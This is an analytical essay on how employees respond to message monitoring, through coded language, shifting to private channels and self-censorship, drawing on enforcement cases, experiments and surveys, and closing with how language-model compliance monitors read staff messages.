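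The filter followed weeks of protest by current and former employees against Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military. Microsoft confirmed that it had acted, and said it was dealing with bulk email. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw told The Intercept that political emails had gone to tens of thousands of employees, that mass emails unrelated to work were not appropriate, and that staff could opt in to a forum for political discussion. Nolan (2025), in *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’*, also quoted the protest group No Azure for Apartheid, which called the filter part of a culture of censorship and retaliation.

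Microsoft's explanation fits the timing, since one protester had sent a mass email that same week, but it fits the filter less well. A rule against bulk email would count recipients, but The Intercept reported that the filter stopped every email that mentioned Palestine. It would also have stopped an employee's email asking a manager for leave because of relatives in Gaza.

The filter held messages back instead of flagging them for a reviewer, so this was not quite keyword monitoring. Because staff could see which messages failed, they worked out several of the filtered words within about a day. But the misspellings in the report were tests, and neither article describes staff using them in everyday email. The case shows how quickly employees can learn what a filter blocks when they can see its effects, but not how they write afterward.

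In November 2014 the FCA fined five banks a total of $1.77 billion because their currency dealers had shared confidential client information and coordinated trades to profit from a benchmark exchange rate. The Jordan Times reported that dealers used code names for clients and gave their chat rooms names such as "the players" and "1 team, 1 dream". The code names hid clients' identities, which were a breach to reveal, while the chat room names hid nothing and sound like boasting.

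Much of the other talk was just as open. One participant in a chat room that included Barclays traders called the group "the 3 musketeers" and wrote "we all die together", according to Financial Reporter. Interest-rate traders could be equally careless. In the 2012 notice against Barclays over Libor, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing between banks, an outside trader thanked a Barclays trader for a helpful rate by promising to open a bottle of Bollinger. A lexicon of market terms would have missed that message because it was a cheerful thank-you, not because anyone had disguised it.

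Perhaps the dealers didn't use more elaborate code because they didn't expect anyone to read their chat room. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) to UBS, which covers 2008 to 2013, describes a bank that left its currency traders' managers to police the risks. Some of those managers knew about the misconduct or took part in it, and it went undetected for years.

Monitoring has increased since then, and so has talk of evasion. Behavox's *Can a Computer Learn to Speak Trader?* (2025), an article on the vendor's website, describes traders who respell words or use emojis to avoid a lexicon. It also describes metaphors that may hint at spoofing, such as throwing "some chum in the water". An executive at Global Relay, another vendor, said traders used to believe that a made-up word was enough to hide something shady. Both companies sell software that they say can decode such messages, so they benefit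 if customers think the practice is common. The Behavox article gives no count of how often it happens.

The enforcement cases can't show how many traders used code names either, though they are good evidence that some did. Regulators publish only the messages they found and understood, so the record leaves out messages in codes that worked and messages from honest traders who dropped a risky-sounding word.

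### When code is worth its cost

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, explain why people accept the drawbacks of coded language with the example of a driver stopped for running a red light. The driver wants to bribe the police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. A driver who says nothing gets a ticket. A blunt offer works if the officer is corrupt but leads to arrest if the officer is honest. If the driver hints, perhaps by asking whether they could settle the matter here, a corrupt officer takes the money. An honest officer may understand the hint but can't prove anything in court, so the driver gets only the ticket.

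With invented figures of $50 for the bribe, $200 for the ticket and $5,000 for an arrest, and with half of all officers honest, the driver's costs are:

| Driver's choice | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Hint | $50 | $200 | $125 |
| Blunt offer | $50 | $5,000 | $2,525 |

Hinting is the driver's best choice because a corrupt officer only has to understand the offer, while an honest one needs proof and so acts only on more direct words. Pinker and colleagues show that hinting would never be best if both kinds of officer responded to the driver's words in the same way and the chance of a response rose steadily with directness. The driver would then do best to make a blunt offer if honest officers were rare enough (below about 3% with these figures) and otherwise to keep quiet.

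A colleague can act on a hint, which may be entirely innocent, but a compliance reviewer needs something definite before passing an alert to someone senior. A keyword monitor widens this gap because it misses any hint that contains no listed word. If a monitor detected hints as well as colleagues do, and reviewers acted on what it found, the gap would close and staff would have to choose between speaking plainly and saying nothing.

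In the driver's model, a corrupt officer always understands the hint. If 40% of corrupt officers missed it, the average cost of hinting would rise from $125 to $155, which is still less than the ticket, because a misunderstanding costs the driver nothing extra. But if a nurse hints that a dose looks too high, a misunderstanding could kill the patient. Code is worth using when being quoted could do serious harm and a misunderstanding would do little. This may be why the currency dealers used it for clients' names. Dealers who mention the same few clients every day can agree on code names once, and are unlikely to be misunderstood after that.

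People also hint when the listener is certain to understand. Pinker and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, speaking bluntly can damage a relationship, as when a junior employee tells a manager that the manager made a mistake. Second, people behave as if someone else were listening. An eavesdropper would understand plain words but lacks the context behind a hint, so the speaker can always deny what the hint meant. On a monitored system, a reviewer or an opposing lawyer may actually read the message years later without that context, which gives even honest staff a reason to hint.

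The first reason applies with or without a monitor, so an archive full of euphemism isn't evidence that monitoring caused it.

Pinker and colleagues offered a theory and a list of predictions but no data. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* credits a later study by Lee and Pinker with some supporting evidence, from people's judgments of what a speaker meant. But a hint doesn't always protect the person who gives it. *Communication and deniability* points out that some denials are much more credible than others. A buyer who wrote about "the holiday fund" will struggle to explain it if the department has never had one.

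## Changing the channel: private phones, calls and talk in person

A buyer who suspects a kickback but doesn't want to write the word can say it over the phone. Moving a conversation from a monitored channel to one that nobody monitors or records is called channel shift. The listener hears plain words, and channel shift came a close second to coded language in the choice model.

People shift channels for different reasons. A broker who phones a friend with a tip about an unannounced takeover is hiding misconduct. One who texts a colleague about a job interview is protecting their privacy. One who answers a client on WhatsApp may do so only because the client wrote there. The first two are reacting to being monitored, but the third would send the same message if the firm monitored nothing. All three leave the same gap in the firm's archive, and a single chat can include lunch plans, a client's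 order and a complaint about the boss.

### WhatsApp and personal phones in finance

US brokers and investment advisers must keep many of their business messages so that regulators can inspect them. Since December 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has penalised firms that kept no copy of business messages their staff sent on their own phones, by text or on apps such as WhatsApp. Regulators call these off-channel communications. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the first case cost one bank's brokerage arm $200 million. A round of penalties in September 2022, including some from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, cost more than a dozen firms over $1.8 billion.

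The law firm Seward & Kissel (2023) reported that by August 2023 the SEC alone had brought 30 actions and ordered over $1.5 billion in penalties. The SEC's total since October 2021 is 95 actions and $2.3 billion, according to a release reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Penalties in the later 65 actions therefore averaged about $12 million each, compared with at least $50 million for the first 30.

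Twelve firms settled in January 2025 for a combined $63.1 million. The SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025) lists $12 million from three Blackstone companies, $11 million from Kohlberg Kravis Roberts and $10 million from Charles Schwab. PJT Partners, which reported itself, paid $600,000. Four months earlier, eleven firms paid $88.2 million, while Qatalyst Partners reported itself and paid nothing, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* (2024).

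Many of the people who should have stopped the texting were doing it too. In the January 2025 cases, the SEC found violations "at multiple levels of authority, including supervisors and senior managers". Reed Smith reported that at many firms in the earlier rounds, nearly everyone whose messages the SEC sampled had used an unapproved channel to some extent. That includes anyone who sent even one such text, but in the August 2023 cases the SEC also found that senior employees used unapproved channels routinely.

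The SEC eased its terms in that January 2025 round. Cook and Ruppert, two executives at the brokers' regulator FINRA, write in *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements* that 77 FINRA member firms settled between 2021 and 2024. Those firms had to hire an independent compliance consultant and tell the SEC when they disciplined staff for off-channel messages. The firms that settled in January 2025 generally had to do neither. Some of the earlier firms asked for the same treatment. The SEC refused, but FINRA said it would scale back the extra supervision plans that their settlements had triggered.

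Enforcement slowed considerably under a new SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, who called the earlier approach "not the way a regulator should act", according to AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules*. Trade bodies have also pressed for narrower rules. The Investment Company Institute, which represents the fund industry, called the past penalties "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

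In July 2026, the SEC's agenda for October included two record-keeping proposals, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). One would clarify or remove the vague "business as such" test, which helps decide which of a broker's messages count as records. Neither is binding unless the SEC adopts it. In a December law firm article, *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC’s “Back to Basics” Era*, Wingfield (2026) warned brokers not to mistake the SEC's new priorities for a change in what regulators care about.

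In *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices*, SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade body, says firms should have to keep only client-facing messages about investment advice or transactions. Under that proposal, a trader who texted a colleague to ask whether a price looked rigged would probably break no SEC record-keeping rule. FINRA's supervision rule would still cover internal messages about securities business, but supervisors couldn't review messages the firm hadn't kept.

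### Did monitoring cause the shift?

The settlements are good evidence that bankers and brokers used private channels on a large scale, but poor evidence of why they did. The SEC charged firms with failing to keep records and failing to supervise staff, and it could prove both without establishing employees' motives.

If nearly everyone in a sample used unapproved channels, misconduct is unlikely to be the usual motive, and convenience is a better explanation. SIFMA says clients use these apps and expect replies on them, though it has an interest in saying so because it wants lighter rules. Clients' habits don't explain every case. RTInsights' *Using AI to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Compliance* (2025) describes a senior managing director in one of the January 2025 cases who messaged several colleagues on an unapproved platform about advice they planned to give a client. They could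 have used the firm's own system, but they may not have wanted their drafts read, or a phone may just have been more convenient.

The dates don't show whether monitoring pushed staff onto private channels. The firms that settled in August 2023 admitted to off-channel messages from about 2019, according to Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Announces Charges Against Broker-Dealer Firms for Recordkeeping Failures* (2023). Brokers had already been screening email for many years, so monitoring alone can't explain why staff moved when they did. But 2019 may only be as far back as the investigators looked.

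Some firms also banned the apps outright, which makes every WhatsApp message about work a violation, whatever the sender's motive. McElligott (2025), in *Why U.S. Financial Firms Are Cautious on AI for Surveillance*, wrote that over 40% of financial institutions still rely on bans, and argued that bans push conversations onto unauthorised devices. This is plausible, though McElligott works for Global Relay, which sells an alternative to bans, and offers no data on how staff responded. If McElligott is right, many staff moved because they had no approved way to use the app, not because somebody would read their messages.

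A bank could separate these causes by offering staff a version of WhatsApp that it records. Suppose 80 of 100 bankers discuss business on private apps, and a year after the recorded version arrives 20 still do. The 60 who switched evidently didn't mind the recording much, so convenience or the ban explains why they had used private apps. The other 20 might be hiding something, guarding their privacy or following an old habit. The settlements include no such comparison. Convenience probably accounts for most of the shift to private apps, but nobody can tell from these cases how much monitoring added.

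In its 2026 release, the SEC said that the 95 cases, along with some unrelated ones, "identified no direct investor harm". This is limited evidence that investors weren't harmed, because the SEC was looking for missing records and couldn't find harm in messages it never saw. In an August 2024 release, quoted in Finextra's *SEC penalises 26 more firms over WhatsApp communications*, it said that the missing messages were unavailable to it in other investigations. The Commission that issued the 2026 release was also criticising its predecessor's priorities.

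### Curtains in a phone factory

An experiment gives better evidence about cause, although it concerned managers watching people work, not reading their messages. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a factory in southern China owned by the world's second-largest mobile phone maker. Managers could see the whole floor, and hat colours showed each person's role.

Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers for a month. Only three executives knew who they were. Other workers taught the students quicker ways to do their tasks, then told them to stop using these methods whenever a manager or customer came into view. One student estimated that a shortcut for attaching bar codes was at least four times as fast as the official method. Workers kept lookouts, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so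 working faster brought no extra pay. They hid the shortcuts because explaining them took effort and using them openly could get workers into trouble.

Bernstein returned planning to make some lines more visible, but a worker remarked that everyone would be more productive with curtains all around the line, so Bernstein tried that instead. Bernstein randomly chose two of the 16 lines making data cards for computers and curtained them off for five months. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so there were four curtained crews and 28 others. Managers could still enter, and the computer system still counted every unit.

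| Defect-free units per hour | Before the curtains | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 curtained crews | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| 28 other crews | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The curtained crews gained 24.9 units an hour relative to the others, or about 11.5% of their starting output. Bernstein's summary gives a gain of 10–15%. Estimates from statistical models that follow each line separately are lower, at 15 to 17 units, or 7–8%. Every estimate was statistically significant, but there were only two curtained lines, so anything unusual about either would have a large effect on the result.

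Workers sometimes try harder because researchers are studying them. Bernstein answers this objection by pointing out that the night crews thought the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, yet the night shift's output rose more, from 212 to 247. That check is useful but imperfect, because the crews swapped shifts about once a month. Workers credited the gain in roughly equal parts to fixing small problems on the spot, trying out ideas before explaining them to managers, and escaping interruptions and the need to hide, so some of the benefit came from having fewer interruptions.

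Workers became more open with each other behind the curtain but no more open with managers. They moved the whiteboard showing hourly output outside the curtain and kept writing smoothed figures on it that always matched the target. They put the true count on computer screens inside.

Bernstein argues that groups get privacy either by blocking the view or by using codes that outsiders can't follow, and that one usually replaces the other. Once the curtain was up, workers had less need for their signals and play-acting. If this holds for messages, an employer that closes off private channels should expect more coded language on the monitored ones. The factory experiment didn't test whether the hiding would return if the curtains came down, because they stayed up through the busy season, and by the time Bernstein could have removed them the factory was reorganising its lines.

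### How hiding leads to more monitoring

Managers who notice people hiding may respond by monitoring them more. Anteby and Chan (2018), in *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance*, described this loop among airport screeners at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). They interviewed 89 screeners and managers at one large urban airport. The loop works as follows:

1. Managers introduce monitoring for a limited purpose. Passengers had complained more than 7,000 times in 2009 alone that belongings had vanished during screening, according to Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye*, and the TSA put cameras at its checkpoints. Managers actually thought airline staff were the likelier thieves, according to a profile of one of the researchers, Boston College's *Curtis Chan*.
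2. Screeners come to feel that managers watch them constantly but don't notice them as individuals. They believed managers looked for small faults, such as checking a phone, and ignored good work, such as calming an anxious passenger.
3. Screeners decide that the cameras are there to catch them, and they try to stay out of sight. They took longer breaks, made extra trips to the bathroom and avoided their supervisors.
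4. Managers see people disappearing, become suspicious and add more monitoring. Screeners take this as proof that they were right about the cameras, and hide more.

This can happen even when both sides are honest. A screener who has done nothing wrong still has a reason to avoid a supervisor who only finds fault, so the supervisor can't find the screener and has a reason to wonder why.

Korn Ferry's *Eyes On You* reports that the researchers themselves had trouble finding anywhere at the airport that wasn't monitored and ended up using space in a nearby hotel. They were probably right to move, and their choice shows that people can have good reasons for leaving monitored places.

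How far the loop goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each new camera leads two more screeners to avoid notice, and managers add one camera for every four screeners who do. Ten cameras lead 20 screeners to hide, which leads to five more cameras, then ten more screeners, and so on in smaller steps. The totals level off at 20 cameras and 40 screeners. If managers instead add a camera for every two screeners, each round brings another ten cameras and the growth never stops. Interviews at one airport can show that both reactions occur, but they can't measure how strong each one is. Chan told Boston College that mistrust in such a cycle "spirals out of control", which is more than the interviews can prove. Anteby and Chan accept that some organisations don't get stuck in it.

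Chan advises managers to ask what the monitoring is for and whether it works, and then to discuss its purpose with staff. Chan thinks it helps if one real purpose is to develop people's skills. That would affect the third step, where staff form a view of what the cameras are for.

Part of this loop has occurred in finance. Firms banned apps, staff used them anyway, regulators imposed penalties, and firms tightened their policies. There is no evidence that tighter policies then drove still more talk onto private phones. The airport loop also depends on managers' suspicion of their staff, whereas in finance the pressure to tighten came from regulators, and at many of these firms the managers were using the same apps.

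### What is lost when frank talk leaves the record

When messages move to a private channel, the monitor can no longer catch them, and its statistics may not show the loss. In the invented firm described earlier, the lexicon caught 12 of the 20 messages that mattered each day. If ten of those 20 moved to private phones, it would catch about six of the remaining ten. A test on the archive would still show 60% recall, although the lexicon would be catching only 30% of all the messages that mattered. Correct alerts would also fall by half, which managers could easily mistake for better behaviour.

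Honest people who switch to calls also lose the written record. A nurse might phone the hospital pharmacy because a dose looks too high. The call may well work better than an email, since the pharmacist answers at once and the nurse can speak bluntly. But the pharmacist on the next shift doesn't know about it, and if three nurses make the same call about the same drug in one month, perhaps nobody will realise there were three.

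Texts on a private phone often survive, so the SEC was able to sample them. A conversation in a corridor leaves no record, and even an official channel may not, as with Google's disappearing chats. Regulators have therefore documented the kind of channel shift that is easiest to find, and how much talk moved to unrecorded calls or meetings is unknown.

Some of that talk would never have happened in writing. The factory workers tried out ideas behind the curtain they wouldn't have tried in front of a manager, and a nurse who would otherwise have kept quiet does far more good by phoning. Such talk helps the rest of the organisation only if its result reaches the people who need it. In the factory it did, because the computers counted every unit. Analysts noticed the higher output after about a month, and outsiders went behind the curtain to see what had changed. A phoned warning isn't counted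 anywhere, so managers will hear of it only if the person who took the call passes it on.

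## Saying nothing: the evidence on self-censorship

If a buyer who suspects a kickback neither writes nor phones, the firm gets no warning, whereas a phone call would at least have reached one person. The best studies of this kind of silence are about ordinary internet users. Workplace studies mostly measure how monitored staff feel about their jobs.

### An experiment on internet users

Festic, Büchi and colleagues ran the most careful experiment, reported in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026). Dataveillance is the automatic, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces by companies and states. The polling firm YouGov recruited a sample that matched German-speaking Swiss internet users by gender, age and education. The analysis covers the 827 people who answered at least 12 of the study's 19 prompts, which arrived every three days over six weeks in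 autumn 2023.

Each prompt brought a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, the study randomly showed the participant a version that mentioned surveillance (70% of the time) or one that didn't. One article reported a new abortion ban in some US states. Its surveillance version reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how the data might be used under the ban. Participants then answered questions about the subject. They thought the study was about reading news online, and nobody in later focus groups had guessed its real purpose.

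Each participant saw both kinds of article, so the researchers could compare each person's responses to the two. Someone who is always cautious online therefore doesn't distort the result.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Change after a surveillance article |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion online | Comfort on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.17 points lower |
| Searching for information | Participant felt comfortable searching and pasted in a result | Odds 13% lower |
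| Disclosing something personal | Participant answered a personal question instead of declining | Odds 23% lower |

These effects are small. If 50 people in 100 would normally have searched, odds 13% lower would leave about 47. If 50 would normally have answered the personal question, 43 or 44 still would. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by 0.17, about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants.

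It isn't clear that a feeling of being watched produced these changes. The researchers asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "My every move is watched online", and the surveillance articles raised that score by only 0.04 points out of 5. Comfort with sharing opinions fell four times as much. Perhaps the scale is too general to measure worry about one subject, such as period-tracking data, or the surveillance articles may have been more alarming than the others. The researchers also dropped two subjects, including household electricity use, because those articles hadn't made participants feel more watched. Dropping them is defensible, but it probably made the remaining effects look slightly larger.

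The experiment doesn't establish whether the effect builds up. Participants who happened to see more surveillance articles were less comfortable searching, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing personal facts. Most participants saw a similar number of articles, about 13 out of 19, so there was little variation to compare. Comfort with sharing opinions also rose by about 0.2 points over the six weeks, perhaps because people got used to the study.

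The estimated effect on opinions ranged from a fall of about 0.50 for some participants to a rise of 0.17 for others. The researchers call the rise a "warming effect" and suggest that some people react to a threatened freedom by using it.

Some of the 33 focus group participants said they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university running it. Festic and colleagues conclude that their study probably underestimated the effect. They may be right, though the participants had just been shown their own results and told what the study was about.

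Other experiments give mixed results, including two in a literature review by Festic and colleagues. In a 2023 experiment by Stoycheff with 540 Americans, a website notice about surveillance had chilling effects but a notice about content moderation did not. In an experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder with 500 mostly female Austrian students, teaching participants about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour.

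### Searches and page views after Snowden

Snowden's disclosures gave researchers a date, June 2013, on which millions of people learned of surveillance that had been going on for years.

The Wikipedia study described earlier relies on that date. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked monthly views of 48 articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects from a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb". Views fell by more than 30% in June 2013. But the list included Hamas, and views of that article had spiked during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without it, the fall was about a quarter, the figure given earlier. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month, which leaves about 10 percentage points that surveillance might explain.

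Penney also checked whether people saw these subjects as sensitive by asking 415 online raters how likely they would be to avoid the subjects under government monitoring. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 2.62, which was higher than for the other questions but still below the midpoint.

The study became evidence in court when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency. The Justice Department hired a statistician to answer it, and Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, made several objections that matter here:

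- Views of the 48 articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May. Snowden's disclosures began in June.
- English Wikipedia loses readers every summer, when schools close. A Wikimedia representative confirmed this under oath, but Penney's model made no adjustment for it.
- Penney counted only views from desktop computers. Mobile devices accounted for about 12% of views at the start of the period and 32% at the end.

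*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an otherwise admiring review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, also noted that mobile views were missing.

The lack of mobile data most weakens Penney's claim that the chill lasted. After June 2013, views of the sensitive articles stopped rising and began to fall by about 26,000 a month, or roughly 1.2% of their level just after the drop. If interest in a subject had stayed flat while readers moved steadily to their phones, desktop views would still have fallen by about 0.8% a month. Penney answered that traffic to Wikipedia as a whole kept growing, but that total included mobile views. Salzberg added an estimate of the missing mobile views, extended the data, and found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level.

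A gradual move to phones can't explain a sudden drop in a single month. The bombing and the summer holidays might explain some of it, but nobody has shown how much. Salzberg worked for the defendant and proposed no better model, so these objections don't show that the effect was zero. Some chilling effect in June 2013 is still plausible, but its size is very uncertain, and the evidence for a lasting effect is poor.

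*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) looked at Google searches instead, using weekly figures throughout 2013 for 282 terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the same government department's watch list, a list of embarrassing subjects that volunteers drew up, and Google's own list of the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or with a friend.

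Searches for the terms that seemed most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 10% after the disclosures. In the United States alone, they fell by about 5%, according to a note by Tucker that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Tucker had expected no effect, while her co-author, who ran an advocacy group, had thought there might be one. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally embarrassing terms such as "eating disorder", which are unlikely to interest intelligence agencies.

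Comparing terms with different ratings in the same weeks is a strength, because a summer dip in all searches wouldn't produce this pattern. The main weakness is that Google publishes only an index from 0 to 100, so a 10% fall in the index can't be turned into a count of searches that people didn't make. The result may also depend on the statistical model. Salzberg noted that in a 2017 version of the paper, an estimate that adjusts for more variables is smaller and not statistically significant.

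Some of the missing searches may have moved elsewhere, which would be channel shift rather than self-censorship. Marthews and Tucker thought this unimportant because DuckDuckGo, a search engine that doesn't track its users, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. But searches for terms like "anthrax" are a tiny share of all searches, so even a very small search engine could have taken many of them.

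Surveys from the time rely on self-reports. Pew Research Center (2015) found that among US adults who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 25% said they had at least somewhat changed how they used technology, and 18% said the same about email. The email figure is the closest of these results to writing a message at work, but someone who changed how they used email may have chosen a stronger password without changing what they wrote.

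Two studies of laws that gave people reason for caution also found little self-censorship. Festic and colleagues' review describes a study of more than seven million comments on ten German political and media Facebook pages, before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. The share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but the researchers saw no other sign of self-censorship. In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people before and after the national security law found no direct chilling effect on expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, which led them to manage their privacy more carefully and participate more in politics. The Hong Kong result calls for some care, since people who fear a security law may not answer a survey frankly.

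### Citizens and employees

These studies are about citizens who learned, or were reminded, that governments and companies collect their data. None covered employees writing to colleagues. There are good reasons to expect a stronger effect at work, but also one good reason to expect it to be weaker.

Almost nobody who looks up "dirty bomb" on Wikipedia ever hears from the government, but an employee whose message raises an alert may have to explain it to a manager, and the employer can dismiss them. Marthews and Tucker, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, describe the usual sceptical argument that drivers react to a police car at the roadside but hardly at all to mass surveillance, because the police car suggests an interest in them in particular. Marthews and Tucker think mass surveillance still chills people. A workplace monitor is closer to the police car, since every alert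 carries a name and goes to a reviewer in the same company. On this argument, studies of citizens understate the chilling effect at work.

However, staff may already expect to be watched. A bank trader who signed a monitoring policy on the first day has had no sudden revelation like the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. When the bank later adds better software, the trader's estimate of the risk may hardly change, so a researcher who compares messages from before and after may find little difference.

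This would make the measured change small even if people were already withholding a lot. Suppose that nurses who expect no monitoring would report a staff shortage in writing on 60 of every 100 short shifts, while nurses who have always assumed that managers read everything report it on 30. The hospital then announces a new monitoring system, and the second group's figure drops to 28. A study of the announcement would find that monitoring reduced reports by two per 100 short shifts, when the expectation of being read had already reduced them by 30. Festic and colleagues make the same point about their own participants, whose data was being collected constantly before the first prompt arrived.

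People who expect to be watched could also grow careless over time. Long experience of monitoring may therefore leave some people habitually cautious and others indifferent, and studies of reactions to sudden news of monitoring can't show which is more common.

### What workplace studies measure

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring at work for decades, and several meta-analyses have pooled the results to estimate average effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers had more positive attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 233 results from 70 separate samples on job satisfaction, stress, performance and counterproductive behaviour, such as theft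 or deliberate slacking.

None of these outcomes measures whether employees stay silent. A nurse can be satisfied with the job, perform well by every measure the hospital uses, and never mention that the ward is short of staff. Holding back bad news might even improve a performance rating. The meta-analyses are still useful because attitudes towards an employer probably affect whether people think it is worth speaking up. If open monitoring does less harm to those attitudes, it may also silence fewer people, but these studies did not test that inference.

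"Electronic monitoring" is also a broad term. It covers keystroke counts, cameras and location tracking as well as messages, and an average across all of them reveals little about any one. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, came closer to studying messages. They surveyed 190 student workers and found that close monitoring, through cameras, data entry records, and recorded chats and phone calls, was associated with lower job satisfaction and weaker emotional attachment to the employer. But the result combines chat recording with cameras, and students in part-time jobs may have less to lose than career staff. A survey at a single moment also can't rule out that employers monitor more closely where staff are already unhappy.

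More recently, Siegel, König and Jörg, in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, tested whether the effect is softened by giving staff a say in the monitoring, and whether it depends on staff thinking the purpose is to develop or control them. But the outcome they measured was again well-being.

Research on employee silence has the opposite gap. It studies what people don't say, but mostly leaves out whether anyone monitors their messages. The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can spread through a whole organisation. Managers who fear criticism, and who assume that staff are self-interested and that management knows best, give them few ways to report bad news. Staff then come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. James Detert and Amy Edmondson later described unspoken rules that employees apply when deciding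 whether to speak, such as never embarrassing the boss in public, never going over the boss's head, and never raising a problem without solid data or a solution.

People follow these rules even in offices with no monitoring, but monitoring might extend them to more conversations. An employee who would never contradict the boss in a meeting may do so freely in a message to one colleague. If a reviewer might read that message, sending it becomes a little more like speaking in the meeting, and the rule about public embarrassment may start to apply. Researchers could test this by asking staff which rules they follow in monitored chats and which in private conversation.

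Surveys that never mention monitoring can show only the background level of silence at work. Amiri's *What organisations lose when employees feel they cannot speak freely* cites a 2026 survey of 2,000 British employees for Mental Health First Aid England, in which 45% did not feel comfortable raising issues at work, including mistakes and risks. Another 15% admitted to preventable mistakes because they had felt unsafe speaking up. These figures don't separate people whose employers read their messages from people whose employers don't, so they can't count as evidence of a chilling effect. They do show how much silence a study would have to subtract to measure the effect of monitoring.

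### Workers who accept monitoring

Qualtrics, which sells software for surveying customers and staff, asked 1,000 office workers whether they would voluntarily give their employer access to their work emails and instant messages to help find and fix problems that staff were having. Forty-three per cent answered "probably yes" or "definitely yes", just under a third were against it, and the rest said "maybe" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *A surprisingly high number of workers say they’re okay with their employer*, Fortune). Benjamin Granger, Qualtrics' chief workplace psychologist, said the share in favour was much higher than human resources leaders had predicted.

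This is evidence against the idea that employees generally dread having their messages read. It fits Ravid and colleagues' finding about openness, since the question described a system with a stated purpose and asked for consent. Workers objected to monitoring of their own social media accounts, even with anonymity, which suggests they had thought about where the employer's legitimate interest stops.

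But the question described less intrusive monitoring than banks use. Granger was talking about anonymous data that employers use to spot burnout or disengagement. A keyword monitor for misconduct identifies the sender, and staff can't opt out. Qualtrics also has a commercial interest in the answer. A fair comparison would show both descriptions to similar groups of workers and measure how far the 43% falls when the software can identify the sender.

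Employees who accept monitoring may still censor what they write. Someone may approve of the software because it catches bullies, yet leave a complaint about a manager out of an email. Average acceptance also matters less than who objects. In a purchasing department of ten, seven people might be willing or undecided and three opposed. If one of those three is the only person who has noticed kickbacks and says nothing, the firm won't hear about them, however comfortable the other seven are.

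## What language models catch that word lists miss

A language model can judge what a hint or euphemism means, but no monitor can flag an email that nobody wrote. Independent researchers have tested models on coded posts, company documents and trading records, but almost all published results on misconduct in staff messages come from vendors or their customers.

### From a written policy to an alert

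The process has four steps, which Global Relay's *AI in Surveillance* describes from a vendor's side:

1. The employer writes down what it wants to find, in ordinary sentences such as "Staff must not accept money or gifts from suppliers".
2. Software gathers the whole conversation, and filters out spam, marketing and disclaimers.
3. The model reads the conversation against the policy, then gives a verdict and a reason.
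4. If the verdict is that something looks wrong, a reviewer reads the conversation and the reason and decides what to do.

*Advanced Real-Time Fraud Detection Using RAG-Based LLMs* (2025) includes a working prompt for the third step. In the prompt, the model is a policy inspector that must rely only on the supplied policies. It must label the conversation "Fraud" or "Normal" and justify the label on the next line.

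Two invented messages from a purchasing department show the difference. The first is "Careful with the new saw, the kickback nearly had my thumb off." A lexicon that lists "kickback" flags it, but a language model lets it pass because the message is about a saw and mentions no supplier or payment. The second is "He'll sign the contract once the holiday fund is topped up." The lexicon misses this one because it contains no listed word. A model given the policy and the earlier messages can raise an alert because a manager's signature seems to depend on a payment, even without information about what "the holiday fund" is.

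The model's stated reason saves the reviewer time, but it may not be the real cause of the verdict. In the fraud prompt the label comes first, so unless the model works through the case beforehand, it is justifying a verdict it has already given. Global Relay also describes a model writing its rationale after deciding that a message is suspicious. A model can also find something to comment on in almost any message. In *Scout* (2025), a model read a routine email from the energy company Enron about choosing reviewers for staff bonuses. It listed the email's "somewhat authoritative and urgent" tone as a potential concern, then concluded that the email showed no significant sign of fraud.

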